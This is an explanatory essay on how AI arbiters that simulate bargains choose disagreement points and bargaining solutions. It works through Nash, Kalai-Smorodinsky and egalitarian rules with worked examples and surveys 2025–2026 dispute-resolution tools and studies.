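# Challenging the Bargaining Solution and Disagreement Point Chosen by an AI Arbiter

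## What an AI arbiter chooses when it simulates a bargain

Bargaining theory is the branch of economics that studies people who would all gain from an agreement but want different ones. An AI arbiter is an AI system that computes a settlement to a dispute, which either binds the parties directly or is adopted by someone who can bind them. Such a system can simulate a bargain by modeling what each party wants and computing the agreement they would have reached if they had negotiated.

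An AI arbiter that simulates a bargain has to choose a rule for picking one agreement among many and assume what happens if there is no deal, because the parties' wishes alone do not determine which agreement they would have reached. The method looks neutral because the arbiter seems only to give the parties what they would have given themselves. But different choices produce different settlements from the same facts, and a party who gets a worse settlement has a reason to challenge them.

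### One dispute in numbers

*AI Mediators Regulate Emotion and Create Value in Disputes* (Hale and Gratch, 2026) tested AI mediators with a role-play about an online purchase. A buyer orders a basketball jersey for a sick nephew and believes the seller sent the wrong one. The seller says the buyer misread the listing and refuses a refund, and each posts a bad review of the other. The paper expresses each side's priorities as 100 points spread over the issues. The buyer's points, an average from earlier players, were 57 for a full refund, 16 for removal of the seller's review, 14 for keeping the buyer's own review up and 13 for an apology. The average seller, in round numbers, put 39 points on avoiding the refund, 30 on getting the buyer's review removed, 16 on keeping the seller's own review up and 15 on an apology.

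Points like these are utilities, numbers for how much a party values an outcome, and their zero and unit are arbitrary. The buyer evidently cares more than four times as much about the refund as about the apology, but we can't tell from the points whether the buyer cares about the whole dispute as much as the seller does.

The refund can be full, partial or zero, each review can stay or be removed, and each side can apologise or not, so there are 48 possible agreements. Each agreement gives the two parties a pair of utilities, and these pairs form the feasible set. Most of the 48 are wasteful, meaning that one party could gain without the other losing. If a partial refund is worth half the refund points and apologising loses a party no points, only seven agreements are not wasteful. These seven form the Pareto frontier, and both sides apologise in all of them.

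| Refund | Buyer's review | Seller's review | Buyer's points | Seller's points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full | Stays | Removed | 100 | 15 |
| Full | Removed | Removed | 86 | 45 |
| Full | Removed | Stays | 70 | 61 |
| Partial | Removed | Removed | 57.5 | 64.5 |
| Partial | Removed | Stays | 41.5 | 80.5 |
| None | Removed | Removed | 29 | 84 |
| None | Removed | Stays | 13 | 100 |

To choose one of the seven rows, an arbiter also needs a disagreement point and a bargaining solution. The disagreement point is the pair of utilities the parties are assumed to get if there is no deal. A bargaining solution is a rule that picks one outcome for every feasible set and disagreement point. The best-known solution, from the mathematician John Nash, multiplies the parties' gains over the disagreement point and picks the agreement with the largest product.

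Hale and Gratch scored a walk-away as zero for both sides, which suited an experiment in which nobody earned a bonus without a deal. With zero as the disagreement point, Nash's rule picks the third row (70 × 61 = 4,270), and the buyer gets a full refund. In the story, however, a walk-away would mean no refund, no apologies and two bad reviews still up. On the same points, that situation is worth 14 to the buyer and 55 to the seller. Measured from there, the third row gives the seller a gain of only 6. Although neither party's preferences have changed, the largest product now belongs to the fifth row (27.5 × 25.5, about 701), which gives the buyer half the money.

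### Arbiters, mediators and people who can say no

The AI in Hale and Gratch's experiment was a mediator. On the common view they cite, a mediator helps the parties settle voluntarily and does not impose a solution. It could see both sides' points and suggest trades, but either side could still leave. In the collection of role-played disputes that includes the jersey story, about one in five ended without agreement. In one dialogue from the new experiment, the buyer and seller both accepted a refund in return for the jersey but then argued over the reviews and an apology.

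In a negotiation, a party can shape the deal by refusing an offer, bluffing about how much the refund matters, or walking away. Refusal also guards against mistakes, because a party offered less than it could get elsewhere will turn the offer down. When an AI arbiter simulates the bargain, the parties can't refuse or walk away, so a wrong estimate of what one of them could get elsewhere directly affects the result.

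The phrase "the agreement they would have struck" is also ambiguous. It could mean what these people, with their tempers and limited patience, would really have agreed to, or what perfectly informed and rational versions of them would have agreed to. The two differ considerably. Singh, Borkotokey and Kumar (2026), in *Differentiable Normative Guidance for Nash Bargaining Solution Recovery*, note that human negotiators fix on opening offers and often take an early deal when a better one was available, and that AI models trained on records of human negotiations reproduce these habits. Their system takes each party's disagreement point as an input and steers its output towards Nash's solution. On their measure of closeness to that solution, it scored 99.45% on artificial problems, and 88.67% and 54.24% on two collections of human negotiations. Such a system computes a standard that real negotiators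 often miss, rather than a forecast of what the parties would do, so a party cannot refute its result by showing that people in that position usually settle for something else.

### The five choices

An arbiter that simulates a bargain has to decide which agreements count as feasible, how to measure utilities, what the disagreement point is, which bargaining solution to apply, and how much weight to give each party. Only some of these are mostly questions of fact.

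Feasibility depends mainly on what the parties can do and what the law lets them agree to, but the arbiter's small decisions about it can also change the outcome. If the arbiter in the jersey dispute allows any percentage of refund instead of just a half, and the disagreement point is 14 and 55, Nash's rule gives the buyer about 59% of the price instead of 50%.

How strongly one person prefers a refund to an apology is also a question of fact, though it is hard to measure reliably. When Hale and Gratch asked participants to restate their preferences after the dispute, the rank correlation with their earlier answers averaged only 0.58. Observing the buyer and seller does not show how one person's utilities compare with the other's, so giving each side exactly 100 points assumes that the dispute is equally important to both. Nash's rule does not need this comparison, but some other rules do.

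Setting the disagreement point involves both a prediction and a moral judgment. The arbiter has to predict what would happen without a deal, and it can get this wrong. There is also the moral question of whether the result should reflect everything that would happen. For example, the seller's 55 points include 16 for a hostile review that the seller posted during the quarrel, and arguably, posting it should not improve the seller's position.

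The bargaining solution is entirely normative. It states what counts as a fair or reasonable division, and more data about the parties will not show that one rule is correct. In the jersey dispute, the best-known rules happen to pick the same row as Nash's. The weights are normative too, although the law sometimes supplies them, as when it fixes the shares of heirs. They can undo the effect of the other choices. If the arbiter multiplies in the buyer's gain three times and the seller's once when it calculates the product, it again chooses the full refund, even with the disagreement point at 14 and 55.

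### Resource-Rational Contractualism

*Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment* (Levine, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) is the fullest proposal for building simulated bargains into AI systems. Contractualism is a family of moral theories according to which people with different values should look to the agreements they would reach under suitable conditions. The paper proposes that AI systems act on such agreements. It covers AI behaviour in general, not arbitration specifically, but it starts from the fact that AI systems already have to adjudicate between conflicting interests.

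Working out an ideal agreement for every decision would take too much effort, so one proposal is to use a range of approximations. The one that takes the most effort is to have real people negotiate. Virtual bargaining takes less, because the system models the people affected and simulates their negotiation. Applying a ready-made rule, such as "do not open other people's files", takes the least. The system should choose a method based on the stakes and how unusual the case is.

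To make this precise they need a measure of how good an agreement is, and they take Nash's. The mutual benefit of an arrangement *x* for *N* people is

$$\prod_{i=1}^{N} \Delta u_i(x)$$

where Δu<sub>i</sub>(x) is person *i*'s gain in utility "relative to a non-cooperative baseline". (One has to add that nobody's gain may be negative, as otherwise two losses would multiply into a benefit.)

This formula settles both of the contested choices. Multiplying the gains is the choice of bargaining solution, and a different rule, such as the one from Kalai and Smorodinsky that Levine and colleagues mention earlier, would replace the multiplication with something else. The Δ requires a disagreement point, because each person's gain has to be measured from a baseline. The formula also gives everyone equal weight, since no person's gain carries an exponent.

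Levine and colleagues present the Nash product as one compelling way among several to formalise the problem, but they give no procedure for finding the baseline, and their text suggests two candidates. Where they explain mutual benefit in words, they compare the contract with each person's "best outside option", meaning what that person could get by dealing elsewhere. Their formula compares it with non-cooperation, which can have a different value. If the buyer's bank would reverse the card payment, the buyer's outside option is worth at least 57 points, while non-cooperation with the seller, taken by itself, is worth 14. An arbiter that follows the proposal must pick one, and the jersey dispute shows how much the choice can affect the outcome.

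The full objective then subtracts the cost of the tool. The system picks the tool *m* that maximises

$$E\left[\prod_{i=1}^{N} \Delta u_i(x_m) - C(m, x_m)\right]$$

where *x<sub>m</sub>* is the arrangement that tool *m* arrives at, *C* is the cost of getting there (computing time, asking people questions) and *E* stands for the expected value, since the system is unsure of people's utilities. The subtraction brings in a difficulty that the plain product does not have. Multiply all the buyer's points by ten, which should mean nothing, and the plain product still ranks every agreement in the same order. But the benefit is now ten times larger against an unchanged cost, so an expensive simulation may suddenly look worth running. Whether a dispute gets a careful simulation or a quick rule would then depend on an arbitrary unit.

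#### The experiment

Levine and colleagues tested whether language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, can follow instructions to reason in these ways. They first developed the method on 130 cases they wrote, in which a rich stranger offers a man named Hank money to do something to the property of a neighbour who is away and can't be contacted. In the hard cases the damage is trivial and the sum enormous, such as $1 million for replacing one flower with a plastic one. In one of the easy cases, Hank is offered ten cents to pour concrete down the drains.

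Another 240 cases, half hard and half easy, put an AI agent in a similar position. In one, a research assistant could rescue a $1 million grant application by opening a colleague's restricted file while the colleague is offline at a conference. The team drafted these cases with the help of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash model.

The experiment tested four models (DeepSeek R1, Gemini 2.5 Flash, and OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini) with four styles of prompt. A minimal prompt asked for only a yes or no. A rule-based prompt told the model to find the obvious rule and apply it. A virtual bargaining prompt told it to list the people affected, imagine them all present with perfect information and unlimited time, and work out what they would agree to. The fourth prompt told the model to choose between rules and bargaining according to how unusual the case was and how much was at stake.

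All the models did almost perfectly on the easy agent cases. On the hard ones, rule-following took little effort, measured by the amount of text produced, but was often wrong. Virtual bargaining was nearly perfect on both kinds but took the most effort. The mixed prompt fell in between and most clearly helped o4-mini, the smallest model. The minimal prompt did reasonably well with very little effort, though noticeably worse on the hard cases.

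This shows less about simulated bargains than the accuracy figures suggest. The authors set the correct answers themselves by the standard of mutual benefit, with yes correct in every hard case and no in every easy one. The virtual bargaining prompt then told the models to maximise mutual benefit. High accuracy therefore shows that the models could apply the standard they had been given, but it is not evidence that the affected people would have agreed.

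The experiment also didn't test how a model chooses a bargaining solution or a disagreement point. No prompt mentioned the Nash product or a baseline, and every answer was a yes or a no. In the case of Hank and the flower, the neighbour would probably consent for a share of the million, and any sensible bargaining solution would give the same answer. The harder question is how large the share should be, which depends on the bargaining solution and the disagreement point, and a model can answer "yes" without settling it.

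### What exists in 2026

The best-known system with "arbitrator" in its name drafts awards from legal analysis rather than by simulating a bargain. The American Arbitration Association and its International Centre for Dispute Resolution (AAA-ICDR) launched their AI Arbitrator for construction disputes in September 2025. The National Law Review's *The AI Arbitrator Is Here* (2026) reports that, as of May 2026, it took only two-party cases decided on documents alone, with claims of up to $25,000, and both parties had to opt in. The parties upload their submissions and correct the system's summary of the case. A human arbitrator confirms the structure, the system writes a legal analysis and a draft award, and the human reviews and revises the draft before making it final.

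The AAA-ICDR trained its AI system on more than 1,500 earlier construction awards. A legal briefing on Mondaq describes the system as evaluating the merits of the claims and applying the relevant law, and quotes an AAA-ICDR vice president as saying that the human arbitrator "remains responsible for the decision and the signed award". Neither the briefing nor the vice president describes the system as computing a bargain. If a builder claims $20,000 for extra work, the system works out whether the contract and the law entitle the builder to the money. It does not look for an agreement that both sides would prefer to having none, so the loser may end up with nothing.

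The Resolution Simulator, a companion tool launched in March 2026, gives one side a confidential, non-binding forecast of the decision based only on that side's submissions. It simulates an award rather than a bargain, but a party could well use it to estimate what it would get if settlement talks failed.

The tools that do compute a division from the parties' preferences are found in inheritance and divorce. CREA (Conflict Resolution with Equitative Algorithms) is a series of EU-funded projects that began in 2017, and its first round produced two procedures. Dall'Aglio (2019), the mathematician who designed both, describes one of them, "Price-and-rate", in *Fair Division of Goods in the Shadow of Market Values*. A mediator sets a market value for each item, and each party gives every item one to five stars. Three stars leave the item's utility at its market value. Each star above three multiplies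 the utility by a constant that the mediator also chooses, and each star below three divides it by that constant. With a constant of 1.1, a five-star house valued at €200,000 counts as €242,000. The program then finds the division that gives everyone the same fraction of the utility they would get from owning everything, and makes that fraction as large as possible. If the parties have unequal entitlements, their fractions are proportional to those entitlements.

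In the second procedure, "make-your-own-price", the parties bid for the items from a virtual budget, without agreed market values. The program treats the bids as utilities and computes Nash's solution.

CREA computes bargains by two rules, which give different answers. In Dall'Aglio's example, four people share three goods worth 600 in all. With the same star ratings, one person receives goods worth about 137 under the equal-fractions rule and about 158 under Nash's. Dall'Aglio chose the equal-fractions rule for Price-and-rate because he could explain to the parties why their bundles differed in market value, and he could find no similar explanation for Nash's. He does not claim that the equal-fractions rule is better.

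He calls the equal-fractions rule egalitarian, but it is closer to the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution, because it equalises the fraction each person gets of the most they could have had, not their raw gains. Neither procedure includes a term for what happens without a deal. Both measure utility from zero, the value of receiving nothing, so an heir who could happily wait ten years for a court has no advantage over one who needs the money now. Using zero is still a choice of disagreement point, though many people would approve of its effect here.

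The project tested both rules in a laboratory at Luiss University in Rome. Luiss Open's *Il contributo Luiss al progetto CREA* reports that of 68 students who compared divisions of six or eight goods, 51% preferred Nash's and 49% the other. They accepted the computer's proposal in 95% of cases, including when it was not the one they preferred. The near-even split is only weak evidence about real heirs, because the sample was small and no family house was at stake, but it gives a designer no clear popular preference to cite for either rule. The high acceptance rate is a little worrying for anyone who relies on parties to object.

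Giacalone, Hyder-Rahman and colleagues (2025) explain in *Enhancing Access to Justice via LLMs in the Field of Asset Division* that the parties are free to reject the solution CREA proposes. The chatbot added in the second round guides users and explains the algorithm but takes no part in the calculation. Testing of the platform continues in the third round, which runs from 2024 to 2026.

Smartsettle ONE, a commercial tool from the Canadian company iCan Systems, handles disputes about a single sum of money. Each side enters secret bids over several sessions, and the tool declares a settlement once the bids overlap. Thiessen and Holt (2017), in *Resolving Insurance Claims with Smartsettle ONE*, give the formula:

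$$\text{settlement} = \frac{T_c A_c + T_i A_i}{T_c + T_i}$$

Here A<sub>c</sub> and A<sub>i</sub> are the final secret bids of the claimant and the insurer, and T<sub>c</sub> and T<sub>i</sub> are the sizes of their last moves. In the example, the claimant lowers its bid by $7,000, from $55,000 to $48,000, and the insurer raises its bid by $14,000, from $40,000 to $54,000. The insurer pays $52,000, which is $1,000 more than the midpoint of $51,000, because it held back in the first session.

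The result depends on the order in which the parties conceded, so this is not a bargaining solution in the sense defined above. Had the insurer opened at $47,000, the same two final bids would have produced $51,000. If the bids come close without overlapping, the tool can announce a figure inside the gap. A mediator described an optional last step in Law360's *Settlement of legal dispute using B.C.-produced robot mediator called first ever*: three neutral people each enter a figure they consider fair, and the tool takes the middle one and settles between it and the nearer party's bid. The Law Gazette reported that Smartsettle ONE settled a claim of about £2,000 over unpaid course fees in an English online court. The company's other product, Smartsettle Infinity, covers disputes with many issues and parties, where a true bargaining solution would have a larger role, but Thiessen and Holt's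 article omits its additional algorithms.

The AI Arbitrator thus leads to a binding award without computing a bargain, and the bargains that CREA computes are not binding. An experiment from June 2026 comes closer to the arbiter's task because its platform has to predict what the parties would get without a deal. In the registered design (Hakimov, 2026, *Online Dispute Resolution*), two people divide 100 points, and each has a private fallback amount that they receive if they don't agree. Both state how much they want. If the requests add up to more than 100, one version of the platform predicts each person's fallback from their request, using a statistical model fitted to earlier players, and recommends that each get the predicted fallback plus half of the remaining points. With predictions of 30 and 50, the recommendation is 40 and 60. Nash's rule and its main rivals all give the same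 split once the predictions are set, so the choice among these rules doesn't matter, but the predictions do. If the first prediction were 20 instead of 30, that player's recommended share would fall from 40 to 35.

Participants can refuse the recommendation. The registration listed no results as of July 2026. That month the researchers added a version with a stronger correction, in which a player who asks for 60 and whose fallback the model estimates at 40 enters the calculation at 30. Both versions use the same instructions and screen.

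## The Nash, Kalai-Smorodinsky and egalitarian solutions compared

The best-known bargaining solutions all led to the same row in the jersey dispute, so we need a different problem to see how they differ. Suppose two small firms, A and B, share a machine that is free for 120 hours. A gains one point of utility from each hour it uses the machine. B has 40 two-hour jobs, each worth one point to B. If the firms don't agree, the machine stands idle and neither gains anything.

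If A gets *x* points and B gets *y*, B's jobs use 2*y* hours, so an agreement is feasible when

$$x + 2y \le 120 \quad\text{and}\quad y \le 40$$

with neither number negative. The disagreement point is (0, 0). The Pareto frontier is the straight line from (40, 40), where B does all its jobs, to (120, 0), where A has the machine to itself. Along this line, each extra point for B costs A two points.

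### Four rules and four results

The oldest of the rules comes from Nash (1950), in *The Bargaining Problem*. It picks the agreement with the largest product of gains over the disagreement point (*d<sub>A</sub>*, *d<sub>B</sub>*):

$$\max\,(x-d_A)(y-d_B)$$

On the frontier, *x* = 120 − 2*y*, so the product is 120*y* − 2*y*². It is largest where its derivative, 120 − 4*y*, equals zero, which gives *y* = 30, *x* = 60 and a product of 1,800. Each firm then has the machine for 60 hours.

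Kalai and Smorodinsky (1975), in *Other Solutions to Nash's Bargaining Problem*, proposed a rule that starts from the ideal point (*a<sub>A</sub>*, *a<sub>B</sub>*), the most each party could get if the other received only its no-deal utility. Both parties should get the same fraction of their greatest possible gain, and that fraction should be as large as possible:

$$\frac{x-d_A}{a_A-d_A}=\frac{y-d_B}{a_B-d_B}$$

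A could get at most 120 points and B at most 40, so *x*/120 = *y*/40, or *x* = 3*y*. Putting this into *x* + 2*y* = 120 gives *y* = 24 and *x* = 72. Each firm gets 60% of its maximum.

The egalitarian solution, which the economist Ehud Kalai analysed in 1977, equalises the gains themselves and makes them as large as possible:

$$x-d_A=y-d_B$$

Here *x* = *y*, so 3*y* = 120 and both get 40.

An arbiter could also maximise the sum of the utilities. On the frontier the sum is 120 − *y*, which is largest when B gets nothing.

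| Rule | A's points | B's points | A's hours | B's hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Egalitarian | 40 | 40 | 40 | 80 |
| Nash | 60 | 30 | 60 | 60 |
| Kalai-Smorodinsky | 72 | 24 | 72 | 48 |
| Largest sum | 120 | 0 | 120 | 0 |

A would contest the egalitarian rule. B would contest the rule that picks the largest sum, and then Kalai-Smorodinsky. If the arbiter used Nash's rule, A could ask for the 12 extra hours it would get under Kalai-Smorodinsky, and B could ask for the 10 extra jobs it would do under the egalitarian rule.

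### When the choice of rule makes no difference

Many disputes are only about money. Suppose both parties value money linearly, so the last thousand pounds is worth as much to them as the first, and they can divide the sum in any way. If we measure both utilities in pounds, the three solutions coincide.

Let *s* be the surplus, meaning the sum to be divided minus both no-deal amounts. If one party gains *g*, the other gains *s* − *g*. The Nash solution maximizes the product *g*(*s* − *g*), which is largest at *g* = *s*/2. The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution gives both parties the same fraction of their greatest possible gain, which is *s* for each, so each gains *s*/2. The egalitarian solution gives both parties equal gains, which are also *s*/2 each. Nash noted that under these conditions each bargainer makes the same money profit.

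Each party therefore gets its no-deal amount plus half of the surplus, as on the platform in Hakimov's experiment. Neither party would gain by switching between these rules, so only the no-deal outcome is worth contesting.

A cap on one party's share is enough to make the rules give different results. Suppose the parties have £100,000 to divide and the no-deal amounts are zero, but the law forbids B from receiving more than £60,000. The Nash and egalitarian rules still give each party £50,000. The Kalai-Smorodinsky rule now gives A £62,500 and B £37,500, because B's greatest possible gain has fallen. Indivisible goods, attitudes to risk and issues other than money can also make the results differ.

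### Nash's axioms and his proof

An axiom in bargaining theory is a property that a rule ought to have. Nash listed a few axioms and proved that only one rule satisfies them all.

Efficiency rules out any agreement if both parties would prefer another feasible one. Symmetry requires equal utilities when swapping the parties would leave the problem unchanged. Nash took this to express equal bargaining skill. Independence of irrelevant alternatives requires that the choice stay the same when unchosen agreements are removed. The fourth axiom, scale invariance, requires that the chosen agreement stay the same when the zero or unit of a party's utility changes. Nash built it into his account of utility instead of listing it with the others.

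He also assumed that the parties can agree to a lottery, and that the utility of a lottery is the average of the utilities of its outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. Every point on the straight line between two feasible points is then feasible too, which means that the set of feasible points is convex.

The proof takes five steps, which are easy to follow on the machine example.

1. Find the feasible agreement with the largest product of gains, here (60, 30). There can be only one. If two different agreements tied for the largest product, the point halfway between them would have a larger one.
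2. Change the units so that this agreement becomes (1, 1), by dividing A's points by 60 and B's by 30. Scale invariance permits this. The limit *x* + 2*y* ≤ 120 turns into *X* + *Y* ≤ 2.
3. Show that no feasible point lies above the line *X* + *Y* = 2. In the example, the limit on hours guarantees it. In general, convexity does. Suppose (1.5, 0.9) were feasible. The point a tenth of the way there from (1, 1) is (1.05, 0.99), which would also be feasible, and its product is 1.0395. But 1 was supposed to be the largest product.
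4. Draw a large square around the feasible set, with one side on that line and its two halves mirroring each other across the line *X* = *Y*. Treat the square as a bargaining problem of its own. Symmetry requires equal utilities, and efficiency requires them to be as large as possible, so the solution is (1, 1).
5. Remove everything in the square that was not feasible in the original problem. The point (1, 1) is still there, so independence of irrelevant alternatives keeps it as the solution. In the old units, this is (60, 30).

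Any rule that satisfies the four axioms therefore chooses the same outcome as Nash's rule. A party who accepts Nash's framework but objects to (60, 30) has to reject at least one of the axioms.

### Independence of irrelevant alternatives or monotonicity

Critics mostly attack the last step. Suppose B originally had 60 jobs instead of 40. The ideal point would be (120, 60), and the Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky rules would both give (60, 30). If 20 of those jobs then fall through, the firms can still carry out the agreement, because B was going to do only 30. Nash's rule still gives (60, 30), but the Kalai-Smorodinsky rule now gives (72, 24).

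Nash's defence of his axiom supports B. He argued that if two rational people would consider (60, 30) fair when more agreements were available, they should be willing to promise not to pursue the additional ones. Losing them should then not change which agreement is fair.

A can answer that all the lost agreements were good for B. Nakada and Nakamura (2025), in *The Coarse Nash Bargaining Solutions*, quote the economist William Thomson's question about a party in B's position: "why should the compromise be prevented from moving against him?" Nakamura (2025), in *Weak independence of irrelevant alternatives and generalized Nash bargaining solutions*, argues that the axiom keeps a rule from reflecting shifts in bargaining power. But Nakamura points out that this criticism fails if the arbiter already has a measure of social welfare to maximise. The best agreement on a fixed measure remains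 the best when worse ones disappear. A therefore has the better argument if the arbiter is imitating a negotiation, and B has it if the arbiter is ranking outcomes by merit.

Kalai and Smorodinsky replaced the disputed axiom with monotonicity. The survey *Cooperative Game Theoretical Approaches to Negotiation and Group Decision* (Kıbrıs, 2008) defines this as the requirement that a party should not end up worse off when new agreements become feasible and the other party's ideal utility stays the same.

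Nash's rule violates this. Suppose that 20 of B's 40 jobs take two hours each and the other 20 take four. Nash's rule gives (80, 20), so B does only the quick jobs. Then B learns to do the slow jobs in two hours as well. The ideal point is still (120, 40), but Nash's rule moves to (60, 30), and A loses 20 hours because B became more efficient. The Kalai-Smorodinsky result goes from about (68.6, 22.9) to (72, 24), so both firms gain.

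The uniqueness proof for the Kalai-Smorodinsky rule runs in the opposite direction to Nash's, from a smaller set to a larger one. The first step rescales the utilities so that the ideal point is (1, 1), which puts the chosen agreement at (0.6, 0.6) in the example. The next step takes a smaller symmetric set inside the feasible set, with corners at (0, 0), (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.6). By symmetry and efficiency, the solution for this smaller set is (0.6, 0.6). Enlarging it to the full feasible set doesn't change the ideal point, so by monotonicity neither party can lose. Since (0.6, 0.6) is on the frontier of the full set, neither party can gain without the other losing, so the solution is still (0.6, 0.6).

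This monotonicity does not protect A when B's ideal utility rises. If B goes from 40 jobs back to 60, the Kalai-Smorodinsky result moves from (72, 24) to (60, 30), so A loses 12 hours even though more agreements are possible. A would then have a reason to stop B from finding work. One may also doubt whether B's claim should grow because of an outcome in which A gets nothing, which no sensible arbiter would choose.

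The egalitarian rule satisfies a stronger axiom, that making new agreements possible never leaves anyone worse off. It gives (40, 40) whether B has 40 jobs or 60. But it can waste part of the surplus. If B had only 35 jobs, each side would get 35 points, and the machine would stand idle for 15 hours that A could use. The arbiter could give A the spare hours, but A would then have 50 points and would lose ten of them if B found five more jobs, which would violate the stronger axiom.

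| Property | Nash | Kalai-Smorodinsky | Egalitarian |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves no possible gain unused | Yes | Yes | Not always |
| Treats the parties equally in a symmetric problem | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Gives the same agreement in any units | Yes | Yes | No |
| Ignores the loss of agreements it did not choose | Yes | No | Yes |
| Hurts nobody when agreements are added and the ideal point stays the same | No | Yes | Yes |
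| Never hurts anybody when agreements are added | No | No | Yes |

### Whether one party's points are worth as much as the other's

The egalitarian rule also fails scale invariance. Suppose the arbiter counts two points for each of B's jobs instead of one, while B's preferences stay the same. The Nash solution doesn't change, because every product of gains doubles. The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution doesn't change either, because B gets the same fraction of its maximum (48 out of 80 instead of 24 out of 40). But under the egalitarian rule, equal gains are now 60 points each, so A gets 60 hours, 20 more than before, and B gets 30 jobs.

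Maximising the sum is even more sensitive. It gave A the whole machine before, but with three points per job it gives B all the hours B can use.

Applying either of these rules therefore requires knowing whether a job is worth as much to B as an hour is to A. We can't learn this from the firms' choices, just as we couldn't from the buyer's and seller's. The Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky solutions don't require this comparison because they compare each party's gains only with other gains of the same party.

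In an example from Nash's paper, Bill and Jack barter small objects, and Nash computes the result from a table of their utilities. Bill gives Jack a book, a whip, a ball and a bat for a pen, a toy and a knife, so Bill gains 12 and Jack gains 5. Bill gives up the ball even though it is worth 2 to him and only 1 to Jack. If he kept it, the gains would be 14 and 4, and their product would fall from 60 to 56. Bill's 2 and Jack's 1 can't be compared because they are in different units.

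*The Nash Bargaining Solution and Interpersonal Utility Comparisons* (Rachmilevitch, 2012) describes two views of the utility numbers used in bargaining theory. They either represent only each person's own preferences, so nobody can compare them between people, or they are amounts of money that people would pay, which are comparable. An arbiter that takes the second view can apply the egalitarian rule. But if B would pay twice as much for each job, that rule gives B ten fewer jobs than before, because B needs fewer jobs to reach an equal money gain. Rachmilevitch reads scale invariance as a principle of justice that forbids this, since it requires that a party's share not depend on how strongly the other party wants the same thing. Someone who thinks that stronger needs deserve more weight would reject that principle, but would hardly be satisfied with the egalitarian rule either.

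Rachmilevitch also offers a reply to a party that calls its share too low, which is that some legitimate rule would have given that party even less. In the machine dispute, Nash's (60, 30) passes this test, because A would get only 40 under the egalitarian rule and B would get nothing under the largest-sum rule. Among continuous, scale-invariant rules for two parties, only Nash's always gives each party at least the lower of what it would get under those two rules. But this result depends on which two rules are used for the test. If we replace the largest-sum rule with one that makes both parties fall equally far short of their ideal utilities, the only scale-invariant rule that always passes is Kalai-Smorodinsky.

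#### An experiment on the axioms

*On the empirical validity of axioms in unstructured bargaining* (Navarro and Veszteg, 2020) tested whether people's agreements have these properties. The 210 participants, in Paris and Tokyo, were paired at random. Each pair had five minutes to divide 150 virtual hens and could chat and make any offers they liked. The hens laid eggs, which the participants sold for real money at one euro cent or one yen per egg. The 12 situations varied the number of eggs per hen, a heavy tax on production above a limit, and the hens that each side would keep without a deal. These correspond roughly to B's slower work, B's limited number of jobs and the disagreement point.

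The agreements supported efficiency, symmetry, monotonicity and independence of irrelevant alternatives, but not scale invariance. The most common agreement gave both sides equal money, not equal hens. In five situations, equal money left one side worse off than having no deal. A significant fraction of pairs still agreed to it, but rarely when that side would have lost 62% or more of its no-deal payoff. The deal-me-out rule was the best predictor, measured by average distance from the agreements. It splits the money equally unless one side would then get less than its no-deal payoff, in which case that side gets exactly its no-deal payoff. The Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky rules predicted poorly.

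This is a problem for an arbiter that uses Nash's rule and says that the parties would have reached this agreement themselves. But the evidence is weaker for disputes like the one about the jersey. Participants could compare both sides' earnings in money, and there is no such common scale for an apology or a bad review. The stakes were also small, with average earnings of about €11 in Paris, not counting a €7 fee for showing up.

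### Unequal weights

If an arbiter drops symmetry and keeps Nash's other axioms, it gets the weighted Nash rules, which can favour one party:

$$\max\,(x-d_A)^{p}\,(y-d_B)^{1-p}$$

Here *p* is A's weight, between 0 and 1, and equal weights of ½ give the ordinary Nash solution. In the machine example the effect is very simple, because A gets the fraction *p* of the hours. Setting the derivative of the logarithm to zero along the frontier gives

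$$\frac{x}{2y}=\frac{p}{1-p}$$

and 2*y* is the number of hours that B uses. (This holds as long as *p* is at least ⅓. Below that, B runs out of jobs and the result stays at (40, 40).)

So all four results in the first table are weighted Nash results. A weight of ⅓ for A gives the egalitarian outcome, 0.6 gives the Kalai-Smorodinsky outcome, and 1 gives A everything. If an arbiter tells the firms that it used Nash's rule, they learn very little unless they also know the weights.

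Kıbrıs explains that the weights are usually interpreted as bargaining power. That makes sense for predicting a negotiation, where a more skilful party gets more. It is much harder to defend when the arbiter imposes the result, since B could fairly ask why it should lose hours for being a poor negotiator when no negotiation took place. Weights set by a will or a contract don't have this problem.

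### Risk aversion

So far, A's utility has risen by the same amount with every hour. Suppose instead that it equals the square root of A's hours. This makes A risk-averse. It would accept 30 hours for certain in place of a coin flip between all 120 hours and none, although the flip gives 60 hours on average. B is unchanged.

Nash's rule now maximises √*h* × (120 − *h*)/2, where *h* is A's hours. The maximum is at *h* = 40, so A has lost 20 hours by becoming risk-averse. At the old settlement of 60 hours each, one more hour for A used to raise A's utility by about 1.7% and lower B's by the same percentage, so the product of their utilities was at its peak. With the square root, the extra hour raises A's utility by only about 0.8%, so the product increases if the arbiter gives hours to B instead. The two percentages are equal again at 40 hours for A and 80 for B. Under the Kalai-Smorodinsky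 rule, A loses less, going from 72 hours to about 62.

Kihlstrom, Roth and Schmeidler proved the general result in 1981. Under both rules, when agreements involve no risk, replacing a party with a more risk-averse one helps its opponent. In *Nash bargaining and risk aversion* (2016), Rausser and Simon show that this can fail unless the new party is more averse to every possible risk. They prove that for any bargainer there is another who is more averse to all risks except those that include a breakdown or a similarly bad agreement, and who still gets a better deal against every opponent. Under Nash's rule, only attitudes to gambles with bad outcomes matter, so an arbiter that asks A about gambles between 80 and 100 hours would learn nothing useful about how much A should get.

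Risk aversion can also help a party under Nash's rule. In *Risk Aversion and Nash's Solution for Bargaining Games with Risky Outcomes*, Roth and Rothblum (1982) consider agreements that are lotteries and may leave a party worse off than no deal. A settlement paid in shares of a struggling company might be an example. A more risk-averse party needs better terms before it will accept such an agreement, and Nash's rule can give it those terms.

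In an ordinary negotiation, it is at least understandable that the party who most fears a breakdown concedes more. But talks simulated by an AI arbiter can't break down, so A would lose 20 hours for fearing something that will not happen. Risk-averse people are often those who would be hurt most by a loss, so this is one of the better reasons to contest either rule.

It also gives A a reason to hide its fear. If A reports that its utility rises evenly with its hours, Nash's rule gives it 60 hours again. Kıbrıs analyses a similar case, a tariff negotiation between the European Union and a candidate country, and finds that each side does best to appear risk-neutral whatever the other reports. When both do so, they split a single divisible good equally. If an arbiter inferred attitudes to risk from records instead of asking, the parties could not protect themselves this way.

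### The coin-flip objection

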